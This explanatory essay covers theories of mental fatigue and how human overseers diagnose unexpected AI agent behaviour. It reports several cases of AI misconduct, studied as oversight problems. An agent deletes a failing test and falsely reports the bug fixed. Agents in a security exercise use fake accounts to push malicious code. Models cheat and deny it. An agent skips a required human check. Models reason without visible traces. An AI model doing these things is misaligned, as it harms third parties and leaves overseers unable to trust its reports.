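Mental fatigue has other possible explanations besides depletion, lost willingness and changed brain chemistry. A developer may be less alert by the sixth hour, and someone who mostly watches an agent may tire from having too little to do. The expected effect of a break or a bonus depends on the explanation.

### Alertness and the supply of attention

Kahneman (1973) argued in *Attention and Effort* that people have a limited capacity for mental work, which they divide among their current activities. The limit varies with arousal, the body's general state of activation, so a drowsy person has less attention to give. How people divide their attention depends on their intentions, lasting dispositions such as noticing their own name, the demands of the competing activities, and arousal.

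In this model, people choose what to do, but the task largely determines how hard they work at it. Kahneman compares the mind to an electricity generator that burns more fuel when somebody switches on a toaster. He suggests multiplying 83 by 27 in your head, and then imagining that your life depends on remembering four digits for ten seconds. Even then, it seems impossible to work as hard on the digits as on the multiplication. A small experiment also suggested this. Kahneman and two colleagues varied the reward or penalty on each trial between two cents and ten, and measured people's pupils, which widen with effort. The extra money had a marginal effect on pupil size in an easy task and none in a harder one, while difficulty had a large effect.

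Kahneman was explaining how attention changes from second to second, but his model might also explain why performance declines during a long session. If a developer's arousal falls during the afternoon, their capacity falls too, and they may struggle with a bug they could have handled in the morning. Unlike depletion, this doesn't require hard work beforehand. A dull afternoon could also lower capacity, and a surprising test result might restore it.

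Bruya and Tang (2018), in *Is Attention Really Effort?*, object that Kahneman equates attention with effort without clearly defining effort. People pay close attention to games and hobbies, and often experience them as a break. Most of Kahneman's evidence came from laboratories where researchers told people what to attend to, which may be why attention looked like hard work. A developer may concentrate just as closely on a personal project in the evening as on an agent's edits during the day and find only the edits tiring, a difference that the demands of the task can't explain.

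### The pull of other things to do

One possible explanation is that the developer would rather be working on the personal project. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, start from the fact that people can apply the mental processes needed for demanding work to only a few tasks at once. Using them for one task therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the next-best use. On this account, people experience the comparison between the current task and that alternative as effort, which prompts them to put less into the task even though their working memory is as good as before.

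Suppose that checking an agent's first edit is worth 10 to a developer, and reading the news is worth 5. By the tenth similar edit, checking may be worth only 4, so it feels like a struggle. According to *Inattention over time-on-task*, the value of continuing a long task usually falls while the value of the alternatives, which may include daydreaming, rises. *Feeling the force* explains that a task that demands more working memory should have a higher opportunity cost because it leaves less room for daydreaming. A bug with many interacting elements could therefore be more tiring than a simple one without depleting anything.

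The account fits the finding that exhausted people often do better when the reward for a task goes up. It also fits some behaviour at work. *Fatigue, boredom and objectively measured smartphone use at work* compared workers' ratings of their fatigue and boredom with records from their phones. When either rating rose by ten points on a 100-point scale, people were 30 to 40% more likely to use their phones. Fatigue typically rose by about 20 points between morning and afternoon. But people felt more tired and bored after using their phones, which is hard to reconcile with the account, because switching to the phone should have brought some relief if it was the better alternative.

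In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) question why this kind of calculation would need a feeling of fatigue, since the brain could simply switch to the better activity. They add that people with burnout or depression can be too fatigued to enjoy the alternatives, so their fatigue hardly helps them use their time better.

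Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, argue that the idea of cost is ambiguous. A difficult book stops feeling effortful once it becomes gripping, even though television is as appealing as before, so effort seems to depend on how the two compare. But a cyclist climbing a steep hill to a party still feels the effort after hearing that Beyoncé has turned up, even though the ride is now more worthwhile. They propose instead that effort is the experience of resisting a signal to stop, such as pain or frustration. A person who has spent two hours failing to fix a laptop feels effort while resisting the urge to quit. When they give up, the effort stops but the frustration remains. This describes a bad debugging session well, but it doesn't explain why the urge to quit grows. Their objection is also weaker against the opportunity-cost account of debugging than against its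 account of cycling, because they accept that mental effort often seems to depend on the comparison.

### Fatigue as a prompt to reconsider

Hockey (2013) treats fatigue as an emotion that helps people manage their goals. It interrupts an activity that isn't proving worthwhile so that they can turn to other goals. People can override the interruption by trying harder, but the extra effort makes the fatigue worse. Hockey thinks that work causes fatigue mainly when somebody else has set the goal, and that work people start for themselves is rarely tiring.

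Earle, Hockey and colleagues, in *Separating the effects of task load and task motivation*, tested whether fatigue comes from a task's demands or from the effort people decide to put in. Twenty-eight participants managed the air supply of a simulated spacecraft in 100-minute sessions. Automatic controllers normally regulated oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity, but in each session one, three or five of them failed, and participants had to take over by hand. Everyone did all three versions on different days. The researchers told some participants that the spacecraft also carried delicate experiments, which would succeed only if cabin conditions stayed very stable.

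Those participants put in more effort but didn't rate the task as more demanding, and their fatigue rose more steeply as more controllers failed. The result supports Hockey's account and counts against Kahneman's view that the task mostly determines how much effort people put in.

Before and after each session, participants also looked for a faulty point in a network of 30, where the fault spread to every connected point to its right. They could reason from the pattern of good and bad outputs, which takes a lot of working memory, or click on points more or less at random. After the spacecraft task, the more motivated participants relied more on low-effort strategies. A tired developer who keeps asking the agent to "try again" is using a similar low-effort strategy.

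The experiment was small, and participants rated their own effort and fatigue. The result also fits poorly with the idea that meaningful work rarely tires people, because the participants who had more reason to care about the mission became more tired. Hockey could answer that the goal still belonged to the experimenters. But the theory becomes as hard to refute as the old idea of germane load if researchers decide whether a goal was a person's own only after seeing how tired the person is.

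### Glutamate after a day of hard tasks

Wiehler and colleagues agree that people weigh the benefits of mental effort against its downsides, but think the downsides have a physical cause. Nerve cells use glutamate to excite one another, but it can disrupt signals and even become toxic if too much builds up outside the cells. The researchers propose that hours of demanding work cause a build-up in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that helps people override habits and keep track of changing rules. The brain would then limit the build-up by making that area harder to use.

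To test this, Wiehler and colleagues had 40 people do letter tasks for six and a quarter hours. Participants saw about 8,400 letters, with a new one every 1.6 seconds. In one task, they said whether each letter matched an earlier one. In the other, they classified it as a vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case, depending on its colour. Twenty-four participants did hard versions, comparing each letter with the one three places back or switching rules 12 times in every 24 letters. The other 16 did easy versions, comparing each letter with the previous one or switching rules once in every 24. Both groups spent the same time on similar tasks, so the length of the day alone can't explain a difference between them.

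After every 24 letters, participants made four choices between €50 and a smaller reward that involved little or no waiting, effort or risk. Depending on the choice, the €50 came with a longer wait, half an hour of harder letter tasks, half an hour of harder cycling, or a greater risk of winning nothing. The researchers had adjusted the smaller rewards so that each person began the day choosing the €50 about half the time.

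As the day went on, the group with hard tasks increasingly chose the options with less waiting or effort, while the other group didn't. Neither group became more cautious about risk, which suggests that the hard tasks had made waiting and effort less appealing rather than making €50 less appealing. The hard-task group's pupils also widened less when they made these choices later in the day, a sign that they were putting less effort into deciding. Yet both groups answered more than 80% of the letter tasks correctly, and the difference in accuracy between them didn't grow. This looks more like a loss of willingness than a loss of capacity, although participants earned money for correct answers and may have compensated for a decline in capacity by trying harder.

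Participants' ratings of their fatigue rose by about the same amount in the hard-task and easy-task groups. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that people can't feel this kind of fatigue accurately, or that the two groups used the rating scale differently. But if the ratings are accurate, the easy tasks felt just as tiring as the hard ones, and whatever changed the hard-task group's choices doesn't explain the exhaustion people report.

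The evidence about glutamate is weaker than the evidence about choices. Brain scans at the beginning, middle and end of the day measured glutamate in the prefrontal area and in an area that handles vision. By the end, the hard-task group had more glutamate than the easy-task group in the prefrontal area but not in the visual area. The researchers had expected this difference to come from a rise in the hard-task group, but it came from a fall in the easy-task group. They suggest that getting used to the scanner had raised everyone's level in the morning, which is possible, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

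A second measurement fits the hypothesis better. In the hard-task group, glutamate and a related chemical, glutamine, moved more freely in the prefrontal area as the day went on, perhaps because more of them were outside the cells. People with a larger increase in this movement also tended to shift further towards low-cost choices (r = 0.43). The researchers stress that these findings are correlational and that the brain may be regulating some other substance linked to glutamate.

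Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, examines whether the glutamate hypothesis fits the way glutamate normally balances between the inside and outside of cells. Scans of total concentration can't distinguish the two. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* proposes that the physical cause is instead the regulation of ions in the fluid between cells. It also cites an experiment in which brain activity took several minutes to return towards its earlier pattern after a working-memory task, and longer after a harder version. This suggests that the effects of load can outlast the task by minutes, though not necessarily by an afternoon.

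### Watching for rare mistakes

The letter tasks kept participants busy almost continuously, but someone overseeing an agent may spend much of the day waiting for something to go wrong. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Norman Mackworth observed during the Second World War that radar operators detected signals less accurately the longer they watched. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* defines it as a falling probability of noticing rare but important events over time, and mentions air traffic control, nuclear power plants and baggage screening as places where it occurs.

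Psychologists disagree about what causes mental fatigue. Overload theories attribute it to continuous hard work, which uses up attention faster than people can recover it. This gradual loss is closer to depletion than to the momentary overload in cognitive load theory. Underload theories attribute fatigue to monotony, which makes people disengage and think about something else.

There is evidence that performance can suffer when a task demands too much or too little. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites an experiment in which accuracy fell further over time when people also had to remember locations. According to *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, lack of sleep makes extra demands more harmful. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites research in which people did worse on an undemanding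 task than when they had two tasks at once, and a study in which their minds wandered more as the task went on.

*Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early underload theories had trouble explaining why people find such easy work tiring and stressful. Opportunity cost is one possible explanation, since almost any other activity is more attractive than watching an uneventful screen. A third theory, resource control, holds that people have as much attention as before but become less able to keep it on the task. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* partly supports this theory because it found that vigilance and control decline together, though this doesn't establish which causes which.

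A developer working with an agent probably experiences both underload and overload. While the agent works for ten minutes, the developer has little to do except watch commands go by, and may miss the one that deletes a test. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes drivers of automated cars who similarly disengage and turn to other activities. When the agent presents its diagnosis and edits, the developer suddenly has to relate six or nine elements, and may read every line and still fail to see how the cache and the discount interact.

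Vigilance research applies better to waiting for an agent than to checking its edits, because a developer can reread an edit, unlike a radar operator, who can't go back to a missed signal. It may become more relevant to checking as agents improve. Developers would then be looking for rare faults, as baggage screeners do, and rarity is one of the conditions that researchers associate with the vigilance decrement.

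### What would happen if the person rested, or earned more?

The table compares these accounts of fatigue with depletion. Most of the entries are inferences from the proposed mechanism, not experimental results.

| If the person... | Depletion | Arousal | Opportunity cost | Goal management | Glutamate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rests | Working memory recovers | Helps if they return more alert | Helps if the alternatives become less tempting | Helps, but so might dropping the goal | Helps once the brain has cleared the excess |
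| earns more for the task | They try harder, but capacity stays low | Little change | The work feels easier and performance recovers | Performance recovers, but fatigue grows | Performance recovers, but the physical cost remains |
| changes task | Helps if the new material is simple or of a different kind | Helps if the new task is more stimulating | Helps if the new task is worth more to them | Helps if the new goal is more rewarding | Helps if the new task needs less control |
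| chooses the task freely | Little change | Little change if the demands are the same | Less fatigue if they prefer it to the alternatives | Much less fatigue | Little change if it needs as much control |
| works as long with fewer interacting elements | Capacity falls less | Less effort, but alertness may fall | Less fatigue, because they can daydream | Less fatigue if they put in less effort | Less build-up |

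Rest could help under every account, so recovery after rest is weak evidence about the cause of fatigue. Reducing the number of elements in a task is only slightly more informative, because if developers were less tired after a day of simple bugs, that would fit most of the other accounts as well as it fits depletion. Varying pay or free choice would distinguish the accounts better. More money should restore performance that has fallen because the work no longer seems worthwhile, but it shouldn't restore lost working-memory capacity.

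These explanations can also all be true at once. Wiehler and colleagues' proposal combines a physical burden with a decision about whether to bear it, and a developer could be drowsy as well.

### An experiment with developers

An experiment could separate these accounts by varying the number of interacting elements and the length of the session independently. Suppose 50 professional developers each debug unfamiliar programs with an AI agent in four laboratory sessions, held several days apart. Two sessions last one hour and two last five hours. At each length, one session has bugs with about three interacting elements and the other has bugs with about seven. Developers get more bugs in the sessions with simpler ones, so that they spend as much time reading and waiting as they do in the sessions with complex bugs.

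The researchers would plant the bugs so that they knew the causes and, after testing what each developer already knew, could count the elements in advance. They would use recordings of an agent's work so that everyone saw the same diagnoses and waited equally long. The one-hour sessions would follow a quiet morning and finish at the same time of day as the five-hour ones, because people may be less alert later in the day whatever they have been doing. Five-hour sessions are worthwhile because tasks of five or ten minutes may produce boredom rather than fatigue, as *Operational drift* argues about research on mental restoration.

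At the beginning and end of each session, and every hour during the long ones, developers would take three short tests:

- **Capacity:** They remember digits while checking equations, without writing anything down.
- **Willingness:** They choose between a small payment for an easy bug and a larger one for a hard bug. As in Wiehler and colleagues' experiment, the researchers adjust the payments beforehand so that each developer starts near an even split.
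- **Fault detection:** They review several of the agent's edits, some with planted faults. Some faults are visible in a single line, and others make sense only in relation to several elements. The researchers also count good edits that developers reject, so that nobody can score well by rejecting everything.

Developers would rate their fatigue, effort and discomfort separately. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people's discomfort during a working-memory task predicted whether they were willing to repeat it, but the effort they reported didn't. In the final round, the researchers would offer a large bonus for half the questions in the capacity and fault-detection tests. They would also let half the developers keep their phones on the desk throughout.

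If depletion is right, capacity should fall most after five hours of complex bugs, the bonus should not restore it, and developers should mainly miss the faults that involve several elements. If opportunity cost is the main cause, developers should become less willing to take on hard bugs, especially with a phone in reach, but the bonus should restore their performance. Hockey's theory also predicts that performance will recover with the bonus, but developers should then feel more tired and take more shortcuts in a further test without one. The glutamate hypothesis predicts a loss of willingness after the long, complex session with or without a phone on the desk, though only brain scans could link it to glutamate. If the cause is monotony or falling arousal, developers should miss even simple faults after five hours of easy bugs.

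If 50 developers each completed both conditions, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.4 standard deviations between them. Detecting a difference of 0.1, about the size of the ego-depletion effect in the large replications, would take nearly 800 developers. An effect that small would be of theoretical interest but would do little to explain why some developers are exhausted by the end of the day.

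## How an overseer comes to understand unexpected AI behaviour

To find out why an agent misbehaved, an overseer has to troubleshoot, and researchers have described this process in several ways.

Starr and Storey review the main accounts of how people debug. Katz and Anderson divided debugging into four steps: understand the system, test it, locate the error and fix it. Gilmore objected that people are still working out how a program works while they look for the fault. Araki and colleagues described a loop in which developers propose causes, check them and revise their list until they find the bug. Vessey found that experts often start without a suspected cause. They know how the program should behave, notice where it departs from that, and investigate from there.

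Together, these accounts suggest that when something violates a person's expectation, the person thinks of possible causes, tests them, and revises their mental model. People usually repeat these steps. In the live-streamed debugging that Alaboudi and LaToza studied, developers edited and ran their code an average of seven times before they fixed a fault.

### What each step demands of working memory

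In the earlier example, an agent couldn't stop an online shop from double-charging customers, so it deleted the test that detects the double charges and reported the problem as solved.

To notice that something is wrong, the overseer has to compare what they asked for, what the agent reported and what actually happened. These three elements should fit in working memory, but knowing what to expect is harder. If 211 tests pass today, an overseer who knows that the shop had 212 yesterday will be suspicious, while a newcomer will see only that every test passed. A schema for the test suite lets the overseer notice the missing test without comparing two long lists.

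Next, the overseer has to think of possible causes. The instruction may have been only to "make the tests pass", or the agent may have read an old comment calling the test obsolete. The software around the model may have cut off part of the test results, or training may have rewarded the model for passing tests by any means. The overseer has to compare these four causes with two facts, the missing test and the false report, and six elements are more than most people can hold in mind at once. Someone who has seen agents delete tests before can recall the usual causes together, in the order worth checking. Anyone else can write down the causes they think of, but can't list one they have never heard of.

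To test one of the suspected causes, the overseer must keep in mind that cause, the change that will test it, and what should happen if the suspicion is right or wrong. For example, they could forbid changes to the tests, leave everything else alone and run the agent again. An experienced overseer has a schema for this kind of experiment and can concentrate on the result. A novice may change the instruction and delete the old comment at the same time, and then not know which change mattered.

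Finally, the overseer has to relate the result to what they previously believed about the agent and work out what else must change. If a vague instruction caused the problem, they also need to check other tasks with vague instructions. The overseer builds the schema that will make the next diagnosis easier at this step, but it is the easiest step to skip because the shop is already working again.

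### Why a model failure is harder to diagnose

Ordinary bugs can be difficult to diagnose, but people tend to agree eventually on what explains them. Starr and Storey describe an experiment by Böhme and colleagues in which twelve professional engineers spent a month on 27 real bugs. The engineers essentially agreed on the explanation for each bug. They found only four very difficult to diagnose, and blamed this on undocumented parts of the code.

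On July 28, 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, but its study of why the model had acted this way appeared almost three months later.

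Part of the difficulty is that a model's behaviour varies between runs. AISI had run the same exercise 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned action in ten of those runs, or about 8%. Suppose an overseer changes the instructions and wants to know whether that has solved the problem. If the change did nothing and every run still carries the same independent risk, then:

chance of seeing no failure in n runs = (1 − 0.082)ⁿ

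If the change did nothing and the behaviour still occurs in 8% of runs, there is about a 43% chance that ten runs will all be clean, so ten clean runs are weak evidence that the change worked. The overseer would need about 35 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. The 8% is an average across models, so the rate for any one model could be quite different. A developer who has fixed the double discount can often confirm the fix with a single test.

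A model failure also can't usually be traced to a line of code, as the double discount can. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and none of them on its own makes an agent delete tests. This makes the interacting elements hard to count, and even an investigation may not produce a complete list of them.

The cause of unexpected behaviour may lie in training, which most overseers can't inspect. Even those with better access may disagree about it. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI differ over whether to credit improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Either explanation fits good behaviour in a test, but the models should also behave better in ordinary use if the cause is training, and may not if it is awareness.

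The overseer can also ask the model why it did something, but then the explanation comes from the system under suspicion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers investigated the July incident by recreating the exercise as a simulation and examining what the model did and wrote. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. An overseer might have accepted the comforting explanation that the model had simply made a mistake. The researchers also questioned the model directly, and found that it frequently attacked even in situations where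 it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Its answers may not reflect what drives its actions either, but the contradiction shows that a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation.

### Less reasoning to read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is often an overseer's best source of possible causes. If the agent wrote that the test looked obsolete before deleting it, the overseer knows to look for the old comment. Such evidence may be getting scarcer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that oversight includes working out what happened once an incident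 is over, as well as catching an agent's misbehaviour as it happens.

Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so with no written working. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. Deleting a test takes much less reasoning than solving a competition problem, so an agent could presumably do it without leaving any reason in the log.

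A shorter log would probably reduce the overseer's load, since there would be less to read and connect. But it would also make the problem harder to diagnose, because the missing text contained evidence. Low load is a good sign only if the overseer still has the information they need.

### When help prevents learning

An agent's correct diagnosis can act like a worked example only if the developer studies it. If the agent fixes the double discount while the developer does something else, the developer never considers how the cache and the discount interact, so won't form a schema for that interaction. Help that spares the developer the work of understanding a bug may therefore prevent the learning that later oversight depends on.

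*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested this with 78 novices, mostly students, who knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience of React, a popular tool for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build an application for choosing university courses. One group of 26 worked by hand, a second used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used the same model but had to explain each sizeable piece of generated code before adding it. Another AI model graded the explanations and asked guiding questions until the participant gave a good enough answer.

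Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away, planted a fault in each program and gave everyone 30 minutes to repair it. The fault made the program show a course on the screen without waiting for the database to save it, so the course could vanish when the page reloaded.

| Group | Requirements completed | Minutes spent building | Failed to repair the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42% | 88 | 31% |
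| Free use of AI | 100% | 48 | 77% |
| AI with explanations | 100% | 65 | 39% |

The best comparison is between the two groups that used AI, because both finished the application with the same model. Sixteen people in the group that had to explain the code repaired the fault, compared with six in the group that didn't. But the pop-up used to collect explanations included a question about how the code handled "state updates", the part of the program Sankaranarayanan later broke. Of those in the explanation group who succeeded, 64% said the pop-up was the only reason they knew where to look. The difference may therefore be due to a hint about where the fault was as much as to explaining code in general. The explanation group also spent 17 minutes longer on the application, and Sankaranarayanan accepts that the delay itself may have helped.

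The group that worked by hand had the lowest failure rate, but its programs were less than half finished, so participants had less code to search. They had also worked for almost twice as long as the people who used AI freely, so they should have done worse if fatigue had been the main influence on the repair. This is modest evidence that, over two hours, understanding matters more than fatigue.

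The six people who repaired the fault after using AI freely had asked the model for explanations an average of 4.2 times, compared with 0.4 times among those who failed. Asking for explanations probably helped, though people who ask why code works may also already be better programmers. All participants were novices doing one task in one session, and they took the repair test immediately afterwards. Nobody knows how large the gap would be after a month, or among professionals.

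Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied more experienced people. All 52 participants used Python at least weekly, and more than half had programmed for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

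Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills* reports that the group using a chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. (Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points instead of 17.) The chatbot group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, perhaps because the group without AI had more practice. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the chatbot group.

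Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the chatbot users by how they worked. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65% on the quiz. The four who had the chatbot write everything averaged 39%. The four who repeatedly asked the chatbot to find or check their errors had the lowest average, 24%, and were also the slowest, at 31 minutes. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so the averages could easily reflect differences in ability. But repeatedly asking an AI to fix an error is common in debugging, and it doesn't seem to have taught these last four people very much.

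The study lasted about an hour, and the participants had no reason to care about Trio afterwards. Shen and Tamkin also told them to work as fast as possible, which would discourage anyone from studying the chatbot's code. The researchers expect coding agents to have a larger effect than chatbots because agents need even less participation, but they didn't test this.

These results support the idea that people don't learn from work they don't do, but they fit poorly with cognitive load theory's advice about worked examples. A complete solution from a chatbot looks much like a worked example, yet people who struggled alone learned more, as in research on productive failure. Supporters of the theory could reply that a worked example helps only if the person studies it, and chatbot users who asked for explanations did score well. That reply is sensible, but it means learning depends on whether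 people choose to engage with an answer, which the number of interacting elements doesn't predict.

Work done with AI is also a poor guide to what a person can do without it. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), participants who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted results were too optimistic. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, similarly argues that one programmer may use AI to avoid practice and another to supplement it, and their assisted work can look the same. A manager who picks overseers by how well they have worked with an agent could choose someone unable to check it.

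### Cognitive debt

An hour-long experiment can't show what happens to a team over months. Storey calls a team's gradual loss of understanding cognitive debt. Programmers already use the term technical debt for shortcuts in the code that make it harder to change later. Cognitive debt is in people's minds, so a team can have a lot of it even if an agent has written clear code.

Storey builds on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that a program is both its source code and a theory, held by its developers, of what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how they can change it. Usually no single developer holds the whole theory. Storey taught a course in which student teams built software over a semester, and by the seventh or eighth week one team couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned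 them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

Cognitive load theory mostly concerns what one person can hold in mind, but a team can divide knowledge of a system among its members, so that one understands the payments code and another the cache. If an AI agent writes both, the team may have nobody to ask, and an overseer has to work out how the code should behave before they can say what counts as unexpected.

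In a later post, Storey lists stress and fatigue among the costs of cognitive debt, along with slower debugging and less confidence in making changes. Poor understanding may therefore be one cause of the fatigue that developers report, because a developer without schemas for the system has to consider more separate elements in every decision, throughout the day. This is plausible, but Storey's evidence consists of one student team and developers' accounts of their own experience. Nobody has yet established how to measure cognitive debt. Sankaranarayanan tried subtracting the percentage of a group that repaired the fault from the group's average score for its applications, but these are different quantities, so it isn't clear what the result means.

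### Operators who lose practice

Cognitive load theory explains how people acquire schemas, but deals much less with how they lose skills. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge took up this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Engineers automate as much as they can and leave a human operator to monitor the system and take over if it fails. But an operator who no longer runs the plant by hand gets out of practice, and has to take over when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal running.

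Bainbridge added that the first operators of automated plants could rely on what they had learned by working manually, but that later generations would not have this experience. Similarly, many developers who now supervise agents learned to debug before agents existed, so a company may see no decline in oversight until they leave.

Bainbridge also noted that operators needed to know what the plant was currently doing, and that some came in up to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for it. An expert developer called in after an agent has worked alone for three hours would likewise need time to learn what the agent has changed.

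Skilled people can also stop checking an automated system for errors, which psychologists call automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. Participants missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They had much less trouble when monitoring was their only task. Sankaranarayanan cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI improved the quality and speed of work it could do well, but consultants who used it for work beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who worked without it.

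More knowledge won't necessarily prevent complacency. An overseer who knows that there should be 212 tests may still not check the number after fifty sound repairs. Checking a reliable agent less often can be a reasonable use of time, but it gives the overseer less practice, so they may be slower to notice and understand the agent's failures.

### Overseeing without a full mental model

Perhaps overseers don't need to understand so much. Few programmers could explain how a compiler translates their code, yet they rely on compilers because other people have tested them thoroughly. Michael Würsch, one of the developers who replied to Storey, argued that clear specifications, careful reviews and extensive tests should prevent the loss of knowledge. Storey agrees in principle, but thinks agents make it easy for a system to change faster than people can keep up.

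*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, suggests that both reading and writing code are becoming less relevant, and that engineers are instead working on their ability to design systems and direct agents. But engineers may be reading less code because they don't need to or because they have stopped checking, and a survey of their habits can't show which.

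Sankaranarayanan's experiment also offers some support for relying on tests. One of the application's automated checks tested whether a chosen course survived a page reload, so it should have caught the planted fault even if nobody understood the code. At work, the participants would normally still have had a much better AI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make the repair. The 77% failure rate applies to people who have lost access to AI or have a reason not to trust it.

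When a model has failed, the overseer has a reason not to trust it. They can ask another company's model for a second opinion, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several providers, so that model may have the same weakness. It can still be useful if it proposes an experiment that the overseer can run and judge. To judge the experiment, the overseer needs to understand what the result would imply, but not how every part of the system works.

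Tests and monitoring are often enough to stop an agent. AISI contained the July incident long before anyone could explain the model's behaviour. Tests help less in deciding when to restart an agent, because they cover only situations that someone has thought of. People need at least a rough idea of why the agent failed in order to think of the right situations to test.

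## Where the theory fails for systems that keep changing

Cognitive load theory treats what people learn as a lasting gain. That assumption suits a stable subject like fractions much better than it suits AI agents, which keep changing. If an overseer works out why an agent deleted a test, the explanation may no longer hold once the agent has rewritten more of the code or its provider has replaced the model.

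### What a lesson keeps still

When a pupil learns to add fractions, the numbers on the worksheet stay the same, the teacher knows the right answers, and the pupil can take another ten minutes if needed. The pupil will never have to unlearn how to find a common denominator. Cognitive load researchers rely on these conditions when they count a task's elements in advance, mark the test, and treat a new schema as progress. For example, Sweller and colleagues advise giving third-year students less guidance than first-year students because they know much more. This advice assumes that knowledge only accumulates.

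An agent can make these assumptions false within minutes. Suppose a developer is trying to understand the double discount while the agent keeps working on the checkout. Just after the developer learns that the program applies the discount before it saves the price, the agent swaps the two steps. One of the six elements has changed, and the developer's half-finished explanation no longer matches the code. Unlike transient information, the old order of calls is still visible further up the screen, but it is out of date.

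The agent may not wait for the developer either. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an account of building a grading system with AI, describes how an agent can finish a series of changes and save them to the project before it reaches the point where a person should check them. No single step looks like it breaks the rules. The finished system requires a human to accept or override every grade the AI proposes, but its developers had made the equivalent check on their own agent only a preference, and the agent skipped it. Older tools completed one line at a time, so the developer handled each change before the next one was made.

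An agent's behaviour can change even if the model stays the same. A language model responds to its context, the text it receives, which includes the developer's instructions, the files it has opened and the conversation so far. In a long session, the surrounding software may shorten or drop older text to make room. An agent that left the tests alone in the morning because it was told to may have lost that instruction by noon. The developer remembers giving the instruction and has no reason to expect the agent to behave differently.

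Changes to the model itself can be larger. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports tests of whether language models trust algorithms or human experts more, run in mid-2024 and repeated in January 2026 on newer models from the same families. The newer models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the older ones had. Other patterns persisted, such as the tendency of more complex models to choose the better predictor. Someone who had learned the 2024 results could find out which of them still held only by testing again.

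An update can also prevent outsiders from finding the correct explanation for a failure. Once a provider withdraws a model, they can't rerun it to find out why it deleted a test, and its replacement may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the original failure.

### When an old schema is worse than none

Suppose an overseer has learned that an agent always mentions a test in its running explanation before changing it. The overseer can then check that the tests are intact by searching the explanation for the word "test", which takes a few seconds and hardly any working memory. After an update, the agent stops mentioning such changes and deletes a test. The search finds nothing, so the overseer concludes that the tests are untouched. A newcomer who had never learned the agent's habit would have to compare the test files before and after, which is slower and more demanding but would reveal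 the deletion.

According to cognitive load theory, people retrieve a schema when a situation seems to fit it. An updated agent usually appears in the same window under much the same name, so the overseer retrieves the old schema. That schema still reduces load just as much, because load depends on how many elements a person has to handle, not on whether they are true. This ease can be misleading. Sweller and colleagues note that students who find a text easy to read typically think they have understood it and expect to do well in a test, although ease of reading is a poor guide to both understanding and test performance. The overseer's quick search is likely to feel reassuring for the same reason.

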